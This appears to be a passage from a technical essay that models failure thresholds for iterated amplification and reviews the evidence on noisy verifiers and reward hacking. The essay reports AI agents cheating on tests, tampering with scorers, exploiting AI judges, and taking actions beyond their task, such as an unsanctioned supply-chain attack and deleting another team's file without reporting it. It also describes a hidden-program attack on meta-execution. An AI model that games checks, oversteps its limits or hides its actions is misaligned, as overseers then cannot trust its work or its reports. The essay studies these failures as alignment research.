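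Suppose capability amplification adds one unit of ability and multiplies failures by 10, while a vote removes 0.4 units and divides failures by 3.3. Then x/y, the ratio of amplification rounds to votes, must lie between 0.4 and 0.52, so the developer can run two votes for each round. Each such cycle adds 0.2 units of ability and removes about a tenth of the failures. If a vote removed 0.6 units, x/y would have to be both above 0.6 and below 0.52, so no mix could raise ability while reducing failures.

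The condition becomes simpler if ability is measured in doublings of thinking time. Suppose ten combined calls are equivalent to ten times the thinking of one call and fail ten times as often. R then only has to exceed the factor by which the vote cuts each copy's thinking time. In the earlier example, three copies spent a quarter of their time on discussion and voting. Under a time limit, this cuts their thinking time by a factor of 1.33, so R only has to exceed 1.33. If the copies have to share a fixed amount of computation, each thinks for a quarter as long as a single copy would, and R must exceed 4.

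Ten calls are often equivalent to much less than ten times the thinking of one call. If they are equivalent to only twice as much, R must exceed 2.6 under the time limit and 100 under the fixed total.

Christiano also required capability amplification to be efficient enough to supply the ratings for semi-supervised reinforcement learning, in which a model receives ratings on only some of its attempts. He called his condition "quite plausible but definitely not a sure thing".

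### Where a fixed threshold comes from

In the best case, a vote turns a failure probability of ε into cε², where c is about 3 for three independent copies. This reduces the failure probability by a factor of R = 1/(cε), so a vote helps more as the copies become more reliable.

Let N = Δ/Δ′ be the number of rounds of capability amplification needed to repay the vote's cost in ability. One vote followed by N such rounds turns ε into

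cR′^N ε².

This is smaller than ε only if

ε < 1/(cR′^N).

The table shows this threshold for c = 3 and R′ = 10. If the developer starts with capability amplification and votes afterwards, the failure rate grows before the first vote, so it has to start lower.

| Rounds needed to repay one vote (N) | Failure threshold if the vote comes first | Failure threshold if the vote comes last |
|---|---|---|
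| 1 | 3.3% | 0.33% |
| 2 | 0.33% | 0.0033% |
| 3 | 0.033% | 0.000033% |

A vote among three copies with two possible answers has a failure threshold of 50% if the loss of ability doesn't matter. If even one round's worth of ability must be restored, the threshold falls to 3.3%, and it falls tenfold for each further round's worth.

Small differences near the threshold grow quickly. With N = 1, a system whose failure rate starts at half the threshold, 1.67%, fails 0.83% of the time after one cycle, 0.21% after two and 0.013% after three. A system that starts 10% above the threshold, at 3.67%, fails 4.0% of the time after one cycle, 4.9% after two, 7.1% after three and more than 15% after four.

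These cycles only restore the ability that the vote took away. To increase ability overall, the developer has to run more than N rounds between votes, which requires a lower failure probability. A system below the threshold can reach that probability by going through these cycles first. Once it fails only once in a million decisions, the developer can run five rounds of capability amplification after each vote, and failures will still fall over the whole cycle. If one round restores the ability lost in the vote, the other four add new ability.

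### When each cycle adds new failures

Christiano noted that the person and the learning procedure both limit how reliable the system can become. Suppose that each cycle ends by adding a failure floor δ, for example through imperfect training. The failure probability after one cycle is then

cR′^N ε² + δ.

It stays the same from one cycle to the next if this expression equals ε. Solving the quadratic equation gives

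ε = (1 ± √(1 − 4cR′^N δ)) / (2cR′^N).

The lower solution is stable, so a system that starts near it settles there. The upper solution is the new threshold, above which failures grow. Neither solution exists if the number under the square root is negative, so a stable point requires

δ ≤ 1/(4cR′^N).

With c = 3 and R′ = 10, the largest tolerable floor is 0.83% for N = 1, 0.083% for N = 2 and 0.0083% for N = 3. The next table shows the N = 1 case.

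| Failure floor added per cycle (δ) | Failure probability settles at | Starting failure probability must be below |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 3.3% |
| 0.1% | 0.10% | 3.2% |
| 0.5% | 0.61% | 2.7% |
| 0.8% | 1.3% | 2.0% |
| 0.9% | no stable level | none works |

A small floor does little harm because the next vote removes most of the failures it added, but near the limit the system becomes fragile. It is stable when δ is 0.8%, but an increase of a tenth of a percentage point would make failures grow without bound.

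A floor below the limit doesn't cap ability, because the cycles can continue, but it restricts how many rounds the developer can fit between votes. With a floor of one in a million, the developer can fit at most four rounds.

If training adds δ after every round of capability amplification, later rounds multiply the earlier additions. The total added per cycle is then 11δ for N = 2 and 111δ for N = 3, which lowers the largest tolerable δ to about 0.0076% for N = 2 and 0.00008% for N = 3.

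### When a vote helps only by a fixed factor

R may have an upper limit because sound copies miss some bad proposals or share the same flaw. If every vote divides failures by the same R, a full cycle turns ε into

(R′^N/R) ε.

Failures fall only if R is greater than R′^N. This condition doesn't depend on the failure probability, so a system that fails once in a billion decisions improves or worsens by the same factor as one that fails once in a hundred.

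With R′ = 10, a vote that reduces ability by one round's worth must cut failures more than tenfold, and one that reduces it by two rounds' worth must cut them more than a hundredfold. Each value of R therefore limits how much a vote can reduce ability.

| Factor by which a vote divides failures (R) | Largest affordable N when R′ = 2 | Largest affordable N when R′ = 5 | Largest affordable N when R′ = 10 |
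|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.43 | 0.30 |
| 3.3 | 1.7 | 0.75 | 0.52 |
| 10 | 3.3 | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| 34 | 5.1 | 2.2 | 1.5 |

The correlations that Batra and colleagues measured limit R to between 2.6 and 4.7 if harmful failures are equally correlated. At R′ = 10, a vote must then reduce ability by less than about 0.4 to 0.7 of what one round of capability amplification adds.

More votes do not relax this limit. Two votes at best square R, but they also double the loss of ability. If the remaining failures affect every copy, a second vote reduces ability as much as the first and removes almost none of those failures.

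Making the combined system less sensitive to single errors helps by lowering R′. If only half of the failures in a ten-call system do damage, R′ falls from 10 to about 5, and the system can tolerate a vote with R = 3.3 that reduces ability by up to 0.75 of a round, instead of 0.52.

Shared failures may not lower R′ as much as they lower R, even though ten decisions that fail together cause only one failure. Voters all receive the same question, while the calls in capability amplification handle different subquestions. A model that always fails on one type of question can therefore make the whole vote fail on such a question, and each additional subquestion gives it another chance to fail.

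Real systems will probably have some failures that a vote can remove and some that it can't. If a share ρ of failures strikes all three voters, a cycle with a failure floor turns ε into

R′^N (ρε + 3(1−ρ)²ε²) + δ.

With R′ = 10 and N = 1, if 5% of failures are shared, the failure threshold falls from 3.3% to about 1.8% and the largest tolerable floor falls from 0.83% to about 0.23%. If 10% are shared, both fall to zero, because the vote doesn't remove shared failures and multiplying them by 10 restores the original failure rate.

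### Whether a small enough failure rate guarantees success

Christiano argued that if a vote reduces failures superlinearly and capability amplification increases them linearly, combining the two "seems almost guaranteed to work" once the failure rate ε is small enough. A superlinear reduction, such as squaring ε, becomes proportionally larger as ε shrinks. The vote lowers ability by a fixed amount, so a fixed number of rounds of capability amplification restores it. Those rounds multiply the failure rate by a fixed factor, which the vote more than cancels when ε is small enough.

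The conclusion follows from the premises, and the threshold 1/(cR′^N) is one case of it. But how small ε must be depends heavily on how much the vote reduces it. Suppose a vote turns ε into ε^1.5, a weaker cut than squaring. With R′ = 10 and N = 1, the failure rate then falls only if ε starts below 1%. If the vote instead turns ε into ε^1.1, which is still a superlinear gain, ε must start below one in ten billion.

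Christiano expected only a linear reduction in most cases. A superlinear reduction is realistic when ordinary code can count matching answers and the copies fail independently, but it is much less realistic for open-ended proposals from copies of one model. If the gain is only linear, the guarantee no longer holds and the developer has to satisfy the condition R > R′^N.

Linear loss is a safer assumption than it may seem. The chance that at least one of ten copies fails is at most 10ε, whether or not the failures are independent. Persuasion makes a failure more likely to do damage, but even if one failing copy always persuades the other nine, the combined system fails at most 10ε of the time.

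The premise can be false if one round changes how often copies fail in the next. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested how reward hacking, or cheating on a task to pass an automated check, spreads between agents. It ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents on six frontier models. When agents learned that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before the shared record held any submissions. Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated.

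Rejecting a cheat did not undo its influence, as 34% of the agents that saw a cheat an AI reviewer had rejected still cheated. On a new problem with an empty record, agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated at a rate of 70%, compared with 32% for agents that had seen only an empty record. In networks of 256 agents, Vaid found that 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

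If three voters have each seen an accepted cheat and independently imitate it 94% of the time, a majority cheats in 99% of votes. If they imitate it 34% of the time, voting reduces cheating only to 27%. Both rates are far above the thresholds in the first table. A developer could use fresh copies in each round and delete rejected work from the shared record, but Christiano's copies need a common record to carry out long plans.

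The assumption that the work required for a vote does not depend on ε is plausible for a fixed procedure. Three copies spend the same time reading and voting whether they fail once in a hundred decisions or once in a million. The work could still increase with ability, because a more capable copy may write proposals that take longer to check. N would then grow from cycle to cycle, and the threshold would shrink even though the voting rules stayed the same.

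The vote also costs money, which Δ does not include. Christiano told a commenter in 2018 that he wanted the extra cost of his approach, relative to an unaligned AI, to become negligible as systems grew more complex. He would be pessimistic if the extra cost stayed constant at one to ten times the cost of the unaligned AI. A three-copy vote would already be in this range if users had to run all three copies each time. Distillation avoids that expense by using the group only during training, provided that the single trained model keeps the group's reliability.

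The remaining premise is that enough rounds of capability amplification will always restore the ability lost in a vote. Christiano's account of capability amplification describes how this could fail because of an obstruction, which is a division of policies into a weaker and a stronger class such that amplifying a policy from the weaker class never produces one as good as any in the stronger class.

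Christiano's simplest example is a person whose brain contains a random rule for answering strings of ones and zeros. The person hears one digit per second, and nobody can work out the rule except by asking them. A procedure that lasts 1,000 seconds can never find the answer for a string of 1,001 digits, however many copies of the person take part or however often the developer repeats it. Christiano considered this harmless if the answers are just random bits, but a problem if they contain information the system needs to act effectively.

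Christiano also asked whether many copies of a person who has never encountered calculus, each working for a single day, could write a good textbook on general relativity. Any one copy may lack the time to understand the theory, so the understanding would have to be spread across the group. He said this sounded like a hard problem. If a vote removes an ability that the copies cannot regain by working together, no finite N restores it.

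Diminishing returns would cause trouble earlier. If Δ′ falls by half while the vote still reduces ability by the same amount, N doubles. Going from N = 1 to N = 2 lowers the failure probability a system can tolerate from 3.3% to 0.33%.

### Several kinds of ability

The condition adds and subtracts amounts of ability, so Δ and Δ′ must be on the same scale. Christiano's definition of a better policy does not provide such a scale. He ranked one policy at least as high as another if people would be at least as happy with it in any situation likely to arise. This definition may not rank two policies if one is better at programming and the other at translation. Even when it does rank them, it doesn't measure how much better one is.

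The problem matters because voting and capability amplification may affect different abilities. Suppose that a vote lowers a system's programming and translation abilities by one unit each, and a round of capability amplification restores two units of programming but only a quarter of a unit of translation. Programming would recover in half a round, but translation would need four. A developer who averages the two abilities would calculate a loss of one unit and a gain of 1.125, and conclude that one round per vote is enough. After ten votes, each followed by one round, the system would have gained ten units of programming and lost seven and a half of translation.

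To protect every ability, the developer has to choose N based on the ability that recovers most slowly. At N = 4, with c = 3 and R′ = 10, the threshold is 0.0033%. If an ability doesn't recover at all, no failure probability satisfies the condition for it. The developer can give up that ability or let the system consult an outside source for it, as Christiano suggested for translation.

A single test can miss this loss. The system may fully recover its accuracy on questions with one right answer while becoming worse at work that requires one copy to hold a whole problem in mind. Thinking time is a more uniform measure, but an extra hour of thinking helps far more on some tasks than on others.

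### Settings that work separately but not together

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wrote in 2018 that he saw no "consistent simultaneous setting of the variables" at which Christiano's scheme would work. Answering one of his objections seemed to make the others worse. For example, copies that work for a month could understand more than copies that work for a day, but developers could not collect enough examples of month-long work to train on. A perfect imitation of a good person would keep the person's intentions, but Yudkowsky thought learning one would take a dangerously powerful AI. A looser imitation would be easier to learn but might lose those intentions.

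The quantities in the trade-off condition are linked in the same way. Longer discussion might help sound copies reject a bad proposal, which raises R, but it also raises Δ. Splitting a task into smaller pieces could make each piece safer but also increase the number of calls, which raises R′. A favourable R from one experiment and a favourable Δ from another therefore don't show that the condition holds. Researchers would have to measure all four quantities in the same system with the same settings.

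Yudkowsky also questioned whether a system is sound just because its parts are. He imagined good people carrying out the steps of a computer program by hand, without any of them understanding what the program does. The program could pursue a harmful goal even if everyone followed the instructions with good intentions.

In the model, this would be a failure that occurs even at ε = 0. Capability amplification itself would add a failure floor, and voting would not remove it if every copy failed in the same way. Linear loss would then be false, and making the copies more reliable could not fix that.

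Christiano replied that he wanted to start with weak agents that do no harmful optimization, meaning no search for plans that work against the people they serve, and combine them in ways that add ability without introducing such a search. He said his argument did not assume that good parts always make a good whole, and he agreed that the approach fails if no such combination is possible. He thought the disagreement was about how far people can break thinking into parts, and that experiments on simple tasks might settle it. He accepted most of the difficulties as real but did not see why they should be as hard as aligning an AI from scratch.

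Yudkowsky also recalled a proposal to train a million different predictors and have them check one another, which would require about a million times as much computation. Christiano said he had become pessimistic about large ensembles of this kind. He agreed that a millionfold slowdown was unacceptable and thought that even a tenfold one would almost certainly doom the approach.

### Criticisms from the prize contest

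Also in 2018, Christiano offered $10,000 for the best evidence that his approach was doomed, in *Prize for probable problems*. Half of the money went to Wei Dai for points about learning corrigibility in small pieces. Corrigibility is, roughly, a disposition to accept correction and keep people in control. People in the surrounding discussion worried that copies limited to small pieces might lack the skill to understand language or a user's wishes. The system would then refuse all but mechanical tasks or often make mistakes such as hacking a bank when asked to make money.

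Christiano hoped to begin with a core of simple abilities that becomes more competent, including at understanding the user, as the developer amplifies it. This implies a minimum level of ability as well as a maximum failure probability. Below that level, Δ′ may be too small for the cycles to start.

A commenter called eric_langlois won $3,000 for describing a possible attack on meta-execution, Christiano's method of splitting inputs so that no copy sees too much. Meta-execution can probably carry out any computation, as many simple systems can, so an attacker could hide a program in the input and have the system run it without any single copy receiving anything suspicious. Langlois compared this with attacks that build a harmful program out of harmless fragments of code already on a computer. William Saunders added that copies that see less of the input may also find it harder to notice the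 attack.

The same comment contained a broader criticism, which won no prize. Langlois expected iterated amplification to bring modest gains in ability with a small loss of alignment, and larger gains to bring larger losses. A person using the system may be tempted to search by repeatedly asking what an action would lead to and how good that outcome is. If the person misjudges some outcomes, the search fails because it tends to find the ones they wrongly rate highly.

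Suppose one option in a thousand is harmful but looks better than all the others. A search over ten options has a 1% chance of including such an option, and a search over a thousand has a 63% chance. Christiano's model already allows the failure probability to grow with each gain in ability. The criticism is more damaging if new ability comes mainly from wider searches, because R′ then rises each time the search widens. All the copies in a later vote may also make the same misjudgment.

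Another commenter replied that Langlois had partly misunderstood the plan. An early model has to learn corrigibility, not everything the user values, and later versions can use their greater ability to learn what the user wants. Langlois asked why developers could not then train corrigibility into a powerful system directly. The answer was that they could skip amplification if they knew how to do that training without first having a more powerful aligned system. This answer explains why amplification is in the plan, but it doesn't show that the alignment error stays small.

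A late entry to the contest made a criticism that applies directly to the failure floor. It accepted that reliability amplification works as intended, but argued that small errors could still accumulate if no copy recognises them as errors. Each new model learns the slightly altered behaviour of the last. Voting then keeps the copies close to that behaviour, which drifts further from the original with every round.

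The earlier floor calculation assumed that the next vote can remove most of the failures training adds. But if training gives every copy the same hidden flaw, the vote removes none of the failures that flaw causes. With R′ = 10 and one round of capability amplification per cycle, a flaw that causes one failure in a million decisions can make failure almost certain within about seven cycles. A small floor is harmless only if the new failures differ between copies or the voters can recognise them.

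### Measured cheating rates and the thresholds

Companies now publish failure rates for AI agents that readers can compare with these thresholds. Gray Swan, an AI security company, launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. The tracker includes the share of test runs in which an agent cheated on an ordinary task, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes the test as covering 11 environments, with five runs of each variant. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. In one example, an agent that had to free up storage deleted a large file another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

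InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report on the same test, gives the rates for the Claude models, Grok and Gemini 3.8 Flash. The last column shows how many scenarios would produce each average if an agent always cheated in those scenarios and never cheated in the others.

| Model | Average cheating rate | Equivalent number of scenarios out of 25 |
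|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 0.2 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% | 0.3 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% | 1.0 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | 2.0 |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% | 4.7 |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% | 12.7 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | 15.7 |

If these rates were values of ε, the two GPT-6.2 models would be below the 3.3% threshold for N = 1, and the others would be above it. No model would be below the 0.33% threshold for N = 2.

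But ε has to hold for each input, so an average over scenarios doesn't measure it. A score of 0.8% could mean that the agent cheats 0.8% of the time in every scenario, or 20% of the time in one scenario and never in the other 24. A vote followed by one round of capability amplification would reduce failures in the first case, but in the second it would increase them in the scenario where the agent cheats. A score of about 4% could come from an agent that always cheats in a single scenario, where no number of votes would help.

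Five runs are also too few to estimate how often an agent cheats on one variant. An agent that cheats 45% of the time has a 5% chance of completing five runs without cheating. It takes about 90 runs on the same input, all without cheating, to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 3.3%, and about 9,000 to show that it is below 0.033%.

The threshold applies to whatever unit the copies vote on, and a test run can contain many decisions. If a run has 100 decisions, each with the same independent chance of starting a cheat, a rate of 0.8% per run corresponds to about 0.008% per decision, which would meet the threshold even for N = 3. But the copies would then have to vote on every decision, and R′ would have to count every decision in the combined system.

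Measured failure rates can also be too low. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, used an AI monitor to look for cheating in its own cybersecurity tests and treated the results as lower bounds because the monitor could miss some cases. The institute had not prompted any of the models to cheat. But rates in testing can exceed rates in use, because test scenarios may contain more opportunities to cheat than ordinary work does. Most cheating is also milder than the deliberate sabotage in Christiano's model.

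A newer model does not necessarily misbehave less often. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that, in simulated cybersecurity tests, GPT-6 Astra attacked targets outside its task more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 did. The institute had switched off the safeguards that normally block such activity. The later GPT-6.2 Astra has the lowest cheating rate in Gray Swan's table, but that is a different test, so the two results don't show whether the newer version still tends to attack such targets.

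A model may become less safe as its ability rises, even if its failure probability stays constant. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports the institute's warning that more capable models could cheat in ways that do more harm and are harder to detect. Under Christiano's condition, a cycle succeeds if ability rises and failures become no more frequent. If each failure also does more damage as ability rises, R must exceed R′^N by enough to offset the extra harm. Failures that are harder to detect would also raise the recognition error and lower R.

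## Whether training removes failures without a vote

The thresholds in the previous section assume that a model trained to replace a group keeps the group's failures. This is true of imitation, but a model that learns from ratings may fail much less or much more often than the overseer that rates it.

### What a model learns from an overseer that sometimes fails

In imitation, the model learns to predict the overseer's actions. Suppose the overseer takes a good action 99% of the time and a bad one 1% of the time. The usual training score is the average logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the action the overseer took. If the model gives the bad action a probability of p, its average score is

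0.99 log(1−p) + 0.01 log p,

which is highest at p = 0.01. Perfect training therefore produces a model that fails 1% of the time.

In reinforcement learning, the model tries actions and the overseer rates them. Suppose the good action deserves a 1 and the bad action a 0, but the overseer reverses 1% of its ratings at random. The good action then averages 0.99 and the bad one 0.01. A model that maximizes its average rating always takes the good action, so it never fails. If the overseer reverses 40% of its ratings, the good action still leads by 0.6 to 0.4. The lead disappears at 50%, which is also the failure threshold for a majority vote between two answers. Averaging many ratings works like a very large vote during training, so it adds no thinking time for the finished model.

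Christiano thought reinforcement learning already included a form of reliability amplification. If the overseer fails 1% of the time when rating each action, those failures can shift an action's average rating by at most 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the difference between two actions' average ratings by at most 0.02. The model may choose an action slightly worse than the best one, but it should still avoid very bad actions.

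This argument requires a rating scale with fixed limits. If a failing overseer could award 1,000 points, a 1% chance of doing so would add 10 to an action's average. A disaster must also score more than 0.02 below an acceptable result.

Christiano added that training may not find the best policy exactly. The model may then keep some chance of making a bad decision, and later rounds of capability amplification could raise that chance too far. His post says that "capability amplification may still be necessary", but he presumably means reliability amplification, because capability amplification makes the remaining failures more frequent.

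If training leaves each copy with a 1% failure rate, a group that combines ten calls fails 9.6% of the time, as in the earlier example. If this group only rates the next model's actions, training can still average out the group's random errors, and the next model may again fail only about 1% of the time. Failures then don't compound from round to round as they do under imitation. But a group that combines a hundred calls fails 63% of the time, and if each failure reverses a rating, training favours the bad action. People who use a group directly for tasks get its full failure rate.

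### Möhn's experiments

Richard Möhn, a software developer, set out with funding from Christiano to find out whether iterated amplification always needs a separate step for reliability. *Announcing the Farlamp project* describes his plan to add overseer failures to the 2018 iterated amplification system, measure the overall failure rate, and do the same with a version that uses reinforcement learning.

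The 2018 system learned by imitating the combined system's final answers. Christiano and colleagues expected that many important applications would instead use the combined system to define a reward and train the model to maximize it.

Möhn's first experiments used a tiny model on easy tasks, and he was encouraged that the trained model became more reliable than its overseer. This is consistent with the calculation for imitation because random errors are hard to predict. Suppose an overseer is right 90% of the time and gives a different wrong answer each time it fails. A model that samples from what it has learned will also fail 10% of the time, but one that always gives its most likely answer will almost never fail. Möhn's result could have come from this effect, or from a small network's inability to memorize thousands of unrelated mistakes.

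Möhn thought that such small experiments offered few insights. His other results either confirmed what he already understood about the code or were useless because of his mistakes, though he was glad to have found the mistakes before running more expensive experiments.

The project ended before the reinforcement-learning phase, and Möhn never made the comparison that could have tested Christiano's argument. In *I'm leaving AI alignment* (2020), Möhn wrote that Christiano had paid for nine months of work and that the results were not clearly good enough to persuade Christiano to continue funding it. Two other funds rejected Möhn's applications.

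### How much random error training can tolerate

Research on language models has since tested part of the argument. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model makes several attempts at each problem. An automatic checker, such as a set of program tests, takes the place of Christiano's overseer and marks each attempt right or wrong. Training then makes the attempts with above-average marks more likely.

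Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analysed a simple version with one good and one bad kind of attempt. Let J be the probability that the checker accepts a good attempt minus the probability that it accepts a bad one. In their model, the failure probability changes at the rate

dε/dt = −η (J/σ) ε²(1−ε)²,

where η sets the size of the training steps and σ is the standard deviation of the marks. If J is positive, ε falls toward zero. If J is negative, ε rises toward 1. Experiments with a small model on Python problems showed the same reversal at J = 0.

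In this model, the checker's random errors slow learning but don't change where it ends. However, training always stops at some point, and the last failures take the longest to remove. Once nearly all attempts are good, most differences between marks come from the checker's mistakes. The failure probability then falls as 1/t, where t is the amount of training, so going from 1% to 0.1% takes about ten times as much training. If the checker never rejects good work, the failure probability falls as 1/t², and the same improvement takes about three times as much.

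The table applies this formula to a checker that reverses marks at random. Every row uses the same length of training, just enough to reach a failure rate of 0.01% when the checker reverses 1% of marks.

| Marks reversed | J | Remaining failure probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.98 | 0.01% |
| 10% | 0.80 | 0.04% |
| 30% | 0.40 | 0.11% |
| 40% | 0.20 | 0.24% |
| 50% | 0 | no improvement |

Real models can also tolerate considerable random error. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained Qwen3 8B on short Python problems. They reversed the test results for randomly chosen groups, each made up of every attempt at one problem. With up to 20% of groups reversed, the final score stayed within one percentage point of the 89.0% reached with correct results. It was 2 points below that score at 30%, and dropped substantially at 40% and above. Some of these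 differences are smaller than the uncertainty in them. At 20%, the true effect could be anything from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

How the errors are distributed also matters. When Plesner and colleagues reversed every result in 10% of groups, the best score was 89.1%, compared with 90.0% without errors. When they reversed the results of 10% of individual attempts, it was 86.4%. Reversing a whole group reverses every comparison within it, so the average learning signal is multiplied by 1 − 2p, where p is the fraction of groups reversed, but still points in the right direction. Reversing individual attempts changes the comparisons unevenly.

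Wrong answer keys are more like a consistent error, because a question keeps the same wrong answer throughout training. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) replaced some correct answers with the model's own most common wrong answer. Performance stayed close to normal in most settings with up to 30% wrong answers. Qwen models still improved at mathematics and science with 70% wrong answers. Llama models, and Qwen on graph problems, did worse at 50%. Rewarding the wrong answer "17" on one arithmetic problem probably teaches a model little it can use on the next, so the errors do not easily spread.

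These errors still do harm. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviewed 58 studies of faulty checkers, including *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu and Kang, 2026), which also used wrong answers produced by models. Average accuracy on five mathematics tests fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the answers were wrong and by 9.8 points when all the answers were supposed to be wrong. About 16% of the supposedly wrong answers were correct, so experiments of this kind can overstate how much error training tolerates.

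The choice of model may also exaggerate how well training tolerates wrong rewards. Of the 46 studies in the review that trained a model, 44 used a Qwen model. One Qwen model gained 21.4 points on a mathematics test with random rewards, compared with 29.1 points with correct ones. Llama gained little or got worse. Researchers disagree about the reason, but Qwen may already have had the relevant skills or seen the test questions. In another experiment, Qwen2.5-7B scored 72.0% after training with rewards reversed on 40% of questions, close to its normal 75.9%, while Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% were reversed.

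### Errors that a model learns to cause

Reinforcement learning can do much worse than imitation if some bad action reliably earns approval. Suppose the two-action example also includes a trick that does no useful work but always receives a rating of 1. The good action's rating averages 0.99, so a model that maximizes its rating learns the trick and fails every time. If the model at first tries the trick only once in a thousand attempts, the trick adds at most 0.1 percentage points to the overseer's overall error rate, so a developer who checked that rate before training would see nothing unusual.

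Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, produced this effect with arithmetic problems such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. Their two main models began with about 20% of answers correct and reached about 90% with an accurate checker. Moderate random errors only delayed the learning. The researchers then made the checker accept any answer containing a particular word:

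- With "Certainly", the model learned to open with the word and mostly continued to reason correctly. Accuracy stopped improving at about 64%.
- With "python", the model learned to write what looked like a program and then invent its output. Accuracy fell to 0.6%.

The outcome depended on how often the model used a phrase before training and whether the phrase tended to accompany correct work. Phrases linked to poor answers caused collapse if they were common. Rare ones did no harm, because training on correct answers made them even rarer before the model had much chance to be rewarded for using them.

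A checker that made fewer mistakes could even lead to less accurate models. Egashira and colleagues used one checker that accepted wrong answers within a certain distance of the right one. When they narrowed it to accept errors in only one direction, it made fewer mistakes at the start, but the final models were less accurate, probably because they learned to consistently overestimate or underestimate.

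Consistent rejections did less damage than consistent approvals. When the checker rejected every answer in English, Qwen learned to answer in Chinese. The other model, OLMo, kept writing in English but added repetitive words that confused the language detector. Both then learned the arithmetic, though later than usual.

Models have also found weaknesses that nobody planted. Gupta and Joshi describe a run in which 94% of a model's outputs became the phrase "Thought Process:", because the AI judge tended to accept it. In another experiment with an AI judge, 5 of 10 training runs collapsed, mostly because the models learned to submit empty answers. Christiano's 1% argument limits how far a failing overseer can change an action's rating, but only if the overseer fails at most 1% of the time on that action. It does not cover cases like these, because a group of copies with the same blind spot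 may fail every time.

More training doesn't fix these errors, but occasional accurate checks can. Egashira and colleagues used a perfect checker for some training steps. Using it for one step in ten was enough to turn most stalled runs into delayed ones, but preventing collapse required it for one step in two. Even then, the models usually kept the rewarded phrase and learned to combine it with correct work.

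Developers also can't count on noticing the problem from the training marks. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) show that the information available during this kind of training is generally not enough to detect which accepted answers are wrong. They adjusted the training using separate audits of correctness, which reduced accepted errors and increased correct answers in their experiments, including one with a language model.

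### Where the failure floor comes from

The failure floor δ exists partly because training stops before the last failures disappear. Developers also often add a penalty for moving too far from the original model's behaviour. Gupta and Joshi note that with this penalty, the process in Rad and colleagues' model settles at a point that depends on J. Even unlimited training would then leave some failures.

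Another source is failures too rare to appear in training. Egashira and colleagues' runs each included 128,000 attempts, so a failure that occurs once in a million attempts has a 12% chance of appearing in a given run. The overseer can't give a low rating to something the model never does in training. Training may still make the failure less likely if it resembles other behaviour that received low ratings, but this isn't guaranteed.

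Training can also add failures that neither the original model nor the overseer had. In one study that Gupta and Joshi reviewed, a small Llama model trained with faulty marks fell from 73.9% to 43.9% on a test of general science questions. The overseer can also catch fewer mistakes as the model improves, because better models make mistakes that are harder to spot. One checker that worked without an answer key rejected 68% of wrong answers from weaker models but only 17% from stronger ones. These rates were measured outside training, but the same drop during training would lower J as the model improved.

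Imitation training followed by reinforcement learning can turn a small inherited failure rate into a large one. In another reviewed study, six models first imitated example solutions, 1.2% of which cheated by tampering with the tests. The models then trained by reinforcement learning in a setting where they could also tamper with the tests. Two of the six began cheating within 100 steps, and their real performance collapsed. Cheating peaked at 80% to 90% of attempts. Without the imitation step, two of eight models learned to cheat, but their performance only stopped improving. Filtering the imitation data to remove examples that did not actually solve the task prevented the inherited cheating.

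## Long tasks where voting or checking has been made to work

Models still fail sometimes after training, and a long task gives them many chances to fail. Researchers have nevertheless used them to complete very long tasks by voting on or checking each short stretch of work before starting the next.

### How failure grows with the length of a task

METR measures a task's length by how long a skilled person takes to complete it. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR runs a model six times on each task and fits a curve of success against task length. The model's 50% and 80% time horizons are the task lengths at which it succeeds 50% and 80% of the time.

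*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best public models now have a 50% horizon of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. Estimates for tasks this long can be rough. For example, Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, estimates about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours.

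The simplest account of these horizons is the constant-hazard model, in which an AI system is equally likely to fail in every minute of a task. If T is its 50% horizon, it completes a task of length t with probability

2^(−t/T).

The 80% horizon is then 0.32T and the 99% horizon is 0.0145T, where T is the 50% horizon. If T is 27 hours, they are about 8.7 hours and 23 minutes.

Measured horizons shrink faster than the constant-hazard model predicts as the required success rate rises. tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, quotes METR's figures for GPT-5, a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes. The constant-hazard model predicts an 80% horizon of 44 minutes. If the same measured ratio held for a 50% horizon of 27 hours, the 80% horizon would be about 5 hours.

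Tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. METR found that, on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Voting can't help with tasks that a model always fails. Difficulty also doesn't rise evenly with length. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI, while difficulty rises steadily with length outside that range.

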